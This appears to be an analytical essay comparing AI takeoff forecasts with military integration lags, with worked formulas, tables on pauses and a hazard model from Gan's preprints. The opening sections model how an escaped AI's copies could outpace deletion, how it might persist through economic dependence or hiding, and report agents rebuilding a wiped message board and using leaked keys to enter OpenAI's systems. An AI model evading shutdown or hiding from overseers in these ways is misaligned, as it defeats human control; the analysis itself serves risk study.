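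How hard it would be to eliminate an escaped AI model depends on how well people can search for its copies and how quickly it can spread. Suppose investigators search repeatedly, deleting a share *d* of the copies each time, and the remaining copies multiply by a factor *g* between searches. Each round then multiplies the total by (1 − *d*) × *g*. To use invented numbers, if each search deletes 90% of the copies and the rest double, a thousand copies become 200, then 40, then 8. If the rest multiply twelvefold instead, the total grows by 20% each round. Investigators therefore don't need to find every copy at once, as long as copying is slow enough.

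Today's most capable models need expensive servers, which slows copying and limits the places investigators have to search. If better software developed during takeoff let a dangerous model run on ordinary computers, the model could spread to far more machines, and shutting them all down would do enormous damage to the economy. A fast takeoff would make this happen sooner and leave less time to prepare. Even without soldiers, the AI might then stay in operation because people would be unwilling to accept the economic damage of removing it.

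An AI could also avoid the problem by staying hidden. In Cotra's scenario, people keep supplying electricity and chips because they don't know that the agents have taken over. The summer's events make this more worrying, because OpenAI took 68 days to notice what its agents were doing, and those agents weren't trying to hide from human investigators. But during that period the agents depended on OpenAI to start new runs. When OpenAI wiped the first message board, newly started agents rebuilt it, and keys that the Hugging Face attackers left behind later helped agents in another test get into OpenAI's own systems. Surviving without the company's help would be much harder.

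The incidents therefore support the first position on how quickly people notice a problem, but they support the objectors on how easily people recover from it. OpenAI was slow to notice the problem but could stop the agents as soon as it did. The strongest evidence against the objectors would be an AI system that kept running for weeks after its developers had found it and tried to shut it down.

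## Comparing takeoff forecasts with military delays: a worked calculation

Takeoff forecasts and military delays are both lengths of time, so comparing them is mostly subtraction. Take a model that exists when takeoff starts. If takeoff lasts nine months, the military probably has time to give staff accounts on the model, but not to connect it to a planning system for the first time. If takeoff lasts several years, the military has time to integrate the model into nearly everything except some weapons. Even when the delay is short, the military usually can't integrate the last few models before a dangerous one until the dangerous one already exists.

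### Two conditions

Let *t* be the date when a capability generation first exists inside a laboratory, *L* the integration lag at a stated level of military use, and *D* the date when the first dangerous capability arrives. The military fields that generation first if

*t* + *L* < *D*

To field every generation before the next one exists, the military also needs a lag shorter than the gap between generations. If generations come *G* months apart at the normal pace of research, and research now runs *m* times faster, the gap is *G*/*m* months. The military therefore keeps up only if

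*m* < *G*/*L*

With a gap of six months, three different lags give these results:

| Lag | Largest speed-up the military can match | Generations behind at normal pace | Generations behind at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month, the Pentagon's target for new models | 6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 8 months, near the long end for staff use | 0.75 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 36 months, Davidson's figure for procurement | 0.17 | 6 | 12 |

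A limit below 1 means that the military falls behind even if AI doesn't speed up research, and the limit is already below 1 at a lag of 8 months. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 is twice the normal pace, which the military could keep up with only if its lag were less than three months. Among the documented cases, only the NSA's reported eight weeks with Mythos Preview would be short enough.

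The one-month row leaves out the time a model spends inside the laboratory. Adding six weeks for this, as with Mythos Preview, cuts the largest speed-up that can be matched from 6 to 2.4.

The six-month gap between generations is an assumption, and people can disagree about which models are clearly more capable than the last. If generations normally came a year apart, every limit would double. A military with an 8-month lag could then keep up with research running at 1.5 times the normal pace, but one with a 36-month lag would still fall behind at the normal pace.

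### The dates in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, the superhuman coder, Agent-3, arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. A military with a six-month lag would start using Agent-3 in September, three months before superintelligence but in the same month that Agent-4, the superhuman researcher, appears. In the takeoff forecast behind the scenario, Agent-4 follows Agent-3 by only about five months. It would then appear in August, about a month before the military started using Agent-3.

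Military integration therefore comes first if the dangerous capability is superintelligence. If it is Agent-4, integration comes at the same time or slightly later, and a change of a few weeks in either estimate would determine which comes first.

If we count Agent-2's possible ability to escape as a dangerous capability, the date moves up to January 2027. The military would then have had about 13 months to adopt Agent-1, the previous generation, which dates from late 2025. That is enough time for staff use and perhaps for a planning system. Officers would have experience with AI, but only with a model the public had also been using.

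Keeping up with every generation would be much harder. Agent-3 follows Agent-2 by two months, so a military would need a lag of less than two months to field each model before its successor.

### Longer takeoffs

Gan's 18-month takeoff comes from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives the number only as an example and stresses the group's uncertainty. The slow end of the range in *AI 2027* is five times slower than its scenario, which would lengthen the takeoff from nine months to 45 and move superintelligence to December 2030.

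The table shows whether a model that exists on the first day of takeoff would be in military use before dangerous capability arrives. It covers two cases, with dangerous capability arriving either at the end of the takeoff or two thirds of the way through, where *AI 2027* puts Agent-4. "Maybe" means that only part of the estimated range for the lag is short enough.

| Takeoff | Dangerous capability arrives | Access (2–7 months) | Routine staff use (4–9 months) | Replacing a planning model (6 months) | First planning connection (12 months) | Authority over forces (12–84 months) |
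|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Month 6 | Maybe | Maybe | Tie | No | No |
| 9 months | Month 9 | Yes | Maybe | Yes | No | No |
| 18 months | Month 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tie | Tie at best |
| 18 months | Month 18 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| 45 months | Month 30 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |
| 45 months | Month 45 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Maybe |

If a first planning connection takes 24 months instead of the guessed 12, both 18-month rows in that column change to "No". The column for authority over forces is the least reliable.

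Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff don't rule out the 45-month rows. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three years, which leaves 40% for more than three years. He made that estimate before METR's report on Anthropic, and his group has since moved its dates earlier. At the fast end of the range in *AI 2027*, takeoff would last less than eight weeks, and even a delay as short as the NSA's reported one with Mythos Preview would last the whole takeoff.

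A "Yes" in the table can still mean that the military's model is far weaker than the dangerous one, because progress is fastest at the end. Gan's scenario uses a capability scale that runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. When an 18-month takeoff reaches 1, the military's model is at about 0.75 with a one-month lag, about 0.3 with a six-month lag, and only 0.1 with a 12-month lag. A military with a constant six-month lag would be furthest behind in capability at the end.

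### Faster adoption and later release

If AI did some of the integration work, a military could match a larger research speed-up. Suppose paperwork and coding take 5 months of an 8-month lag (an invented split). If AI cut those 5 months by 85%, the military could match research running 1.6 times as fast, up from 0.75 times. Even if AI did that work instantly, the limit would rise only to 2 times, because the other 3 months would remain.

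To match research running ten times as fast, a military would need to finish integrating each new model within 18 days. It could do that only by letting each model inherit its predecessor's approvals, so each would replace the last one after at most a brief examination.

*AI 2027* notes that developers often take a few months to release a model after the first internal results, partly because of safety testing, even when they aren't deliberately withholding it. In the scenario, the closest model to Agent-3 that customers can use in the summer of 2027 is Agent-3-mini, released in July. If the Pentagon met its 30-day target, troops would have Agent-3-mini in August, shortly before Agent-4 appeared. If adoption took six months from release, they would get it in January 2028, a month after superintelligence.

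A four-month wait leaves at most five months for adoption in a nine-month takeoff and at most 41 months in a 45-month takeoff. Withholding models therefore has the most effect on whether military integration precedes dangerous AI capability when takeoff is fast.

### What a pause does to the order

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research, according to IFP, a think tank. Most such proposals concern what laboratories do. If laboratories pause while armed forces keep adopting existing models, military integration moves earlier relative to dangerous capability.

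In the simplest case, a pause of *P* months before the dangerous model exists moves its arrival from *D* to *D* + *P*. This affects the order in the same way as shortening the military's lag by *P* months. A two-week pause would hardly change the table. According to Gan's summary, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that slowing down could allow a year or two for safety work. A year would also be long enough for a first planning connection to come before dangerous capability in a nine-month takeoff.

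But a laboratory that pauses usually keeps acquiring chips. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that stops for a year resumes with four times the chips and works twice as fast. By his formula, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month takeoff would have these effects:

| Milestone | Without a pause | With a 12-month pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of the way through | Month 12 | Month 19 | 7 months |
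| End of takeoff | Month 18 | Month 23 | 5 months |

The time between the two milestones shrinks from six months to about four. The armed forces have more time to adopt the existing model but less time to adopt each later one. A regulator could keep the gap from shrinking by limiting research computing power after the pause.

AI Futures Project suggests starting a slowdown with a temporary pause, which could be enforced by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. Armed forces are customers, so they might get access more easily during such a pause than before it.

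The group also proposes letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. It expects the public would then probably get models before a company's own researchers could use them. A military that received each model six months after training ended would have it three months before the company could use it to help build its successors. That would remove one of the main reasons to expect a laboratory to be far ahead of its military customers.

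Some safety rules would not change whether military integration comes before dangerous capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two ways for a laboratory to find chips for more safety research. Taking them from research on stronger models delays the milestones, but taking them from customers leaves every capability on its original date, so the armed forces gain no time.

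Voluntary commitments may not slow anyone down. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American technology companies signed in September 2026, covers safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that three competing laboratories would take 18 months to get through takeoff. He calculates that a common limit on research would extend this to 69 months, though that figure depends on his assumptions about risk and competition. In 69 months, a military could finish everything in the table except the slowest weapons programmes.

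The effect of a pause also depends on which model is newest when it begins. In AI Futures Project's Plan A, the United States and China pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume in 2040. Five years is longer than every lag in the table except the longest weapons lags. If expert-level AI is not yet dangerous, both militaries could integrate it well before dangerous AI exists. If it is already dangerous, dangerous capability has come before integration, and the pause gives both militaries time to connect the dangerous model to their weapons, unless the agreement forbids it.

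Such a pause might not last five years. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, points out that as computing power grows, a cheating country could reach the frozen frontier faster the longer the pause lasts, leaving its rival less time to respond. In his example, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up when the pause begins but under six months two years later. Voluntary cooperation stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. That would be enough time for a first planning connection but not for most weapons.

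### Danger per month of use and danger per step of capability

Even if military integration comes before dangerous AI capability, a longer takeoff can be safer or more dangerous, depending partly on whether risk builds up with time or with progress. Bostrom drew this distinction in 2014. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives asteroid strikes as an example of a "state risk", which adds up for as long as humanity is exposed to it. Creating the first superintelligence is a "step risk", which spikes around a single event.

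Gan applies both ideas to every stage of takeoff. In his model, the hazard, or rate at which catastrophe can strike at a given moment, is

(*h* + *k* × pace) × *e*^(−*S*)

Here *h* is the hazard per month of operating a model of a given capability, *k* is the hazard per unit of capability gained, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Each extra 0.69 of *S* halves the hazard. Without safety knowledge, a takeoff that spent twice as long at every capability level would double the hazard from operating models. The hazard from building stronger models would stay the same, because the laboratory would gain the same amount of capability.

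In his main scenario, a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% probability of catastrophe, a figure from an AI Futures Project example. He assumes that operating models and improving them contribute equally. Slowing takeoff lowers the probability only if people use the time to learn how to make later models safer. If safety research achieved nothing, cutting research on stronger models to 7.7% of computing power would lengthen takeoff from 18 months to 30 and raise the probability by 5.4 percentage points. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a year's pause at the start, with the freed chips going to safety research, cuts the probability to 15%.

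These papers are November 2026 preprints by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University. He used Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit the text, and says that he checked all of its output. He describes the effect sizes as judgements rather than estimates. The split is more dependable than the percentages because it follows from the definitions. Gan makes the simplifying assumption that the hazard of improving a model rises in proportion to the pace. He notes that if the hazard rises more steeply, a faster catch-up after a pause could add risk.

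Gan's hazard formula has no term for armed forces, so applying it to them is an inference from his model, not one of his results. Training a stronger model creates a hazard in the laboratory, whoever uses the model later. The hazard of operating a model arises wherever it runs, and is probably higher per month if the model helps choose targets than if it drafts reports.

On that reading, a longer takeoff gives the military much more time to use the model before the takeoff ends. Suppose the military puts the first takeoff model into a planning system after six months. It then uses the model for 3 months in a 9-month takeoff, 12 months in an 18-month takeoff, and 39 months in a 45-month takeoff. Making the takeoff five times as long multiplies the months of military use by thirteen, because the delay stays at six months.

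Safety research would offset much of the increase. At the rate Gan assumes, each month of research removes 8.3% of the remaining hazard. If that also applied to the military's model, the total hazard from using it would be about four times as high in the 45-month takeoff as in the nine-month one, instead of thirteen times. Lengthening the takeoff further would add little, because research would already have removed almost all of the hazard. However, the discoveries might take a long time to reach the military's copy of the model on a classified network.

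The same research would also make the laboratory's work safer, so a slower takeoff could reduce the total risk while moving a larger share of it into the armed forces. The effect on the armed forces would be worse if they kept expanding the AI system's role. In Gan's model, operating an AI system becomes less hazardous during a pause, because its capability stays the same while safety knowledge grows. But an army that connected the system to more sensors and weapons during the pause could make it more dangerous each month, even if no one trained a new one.
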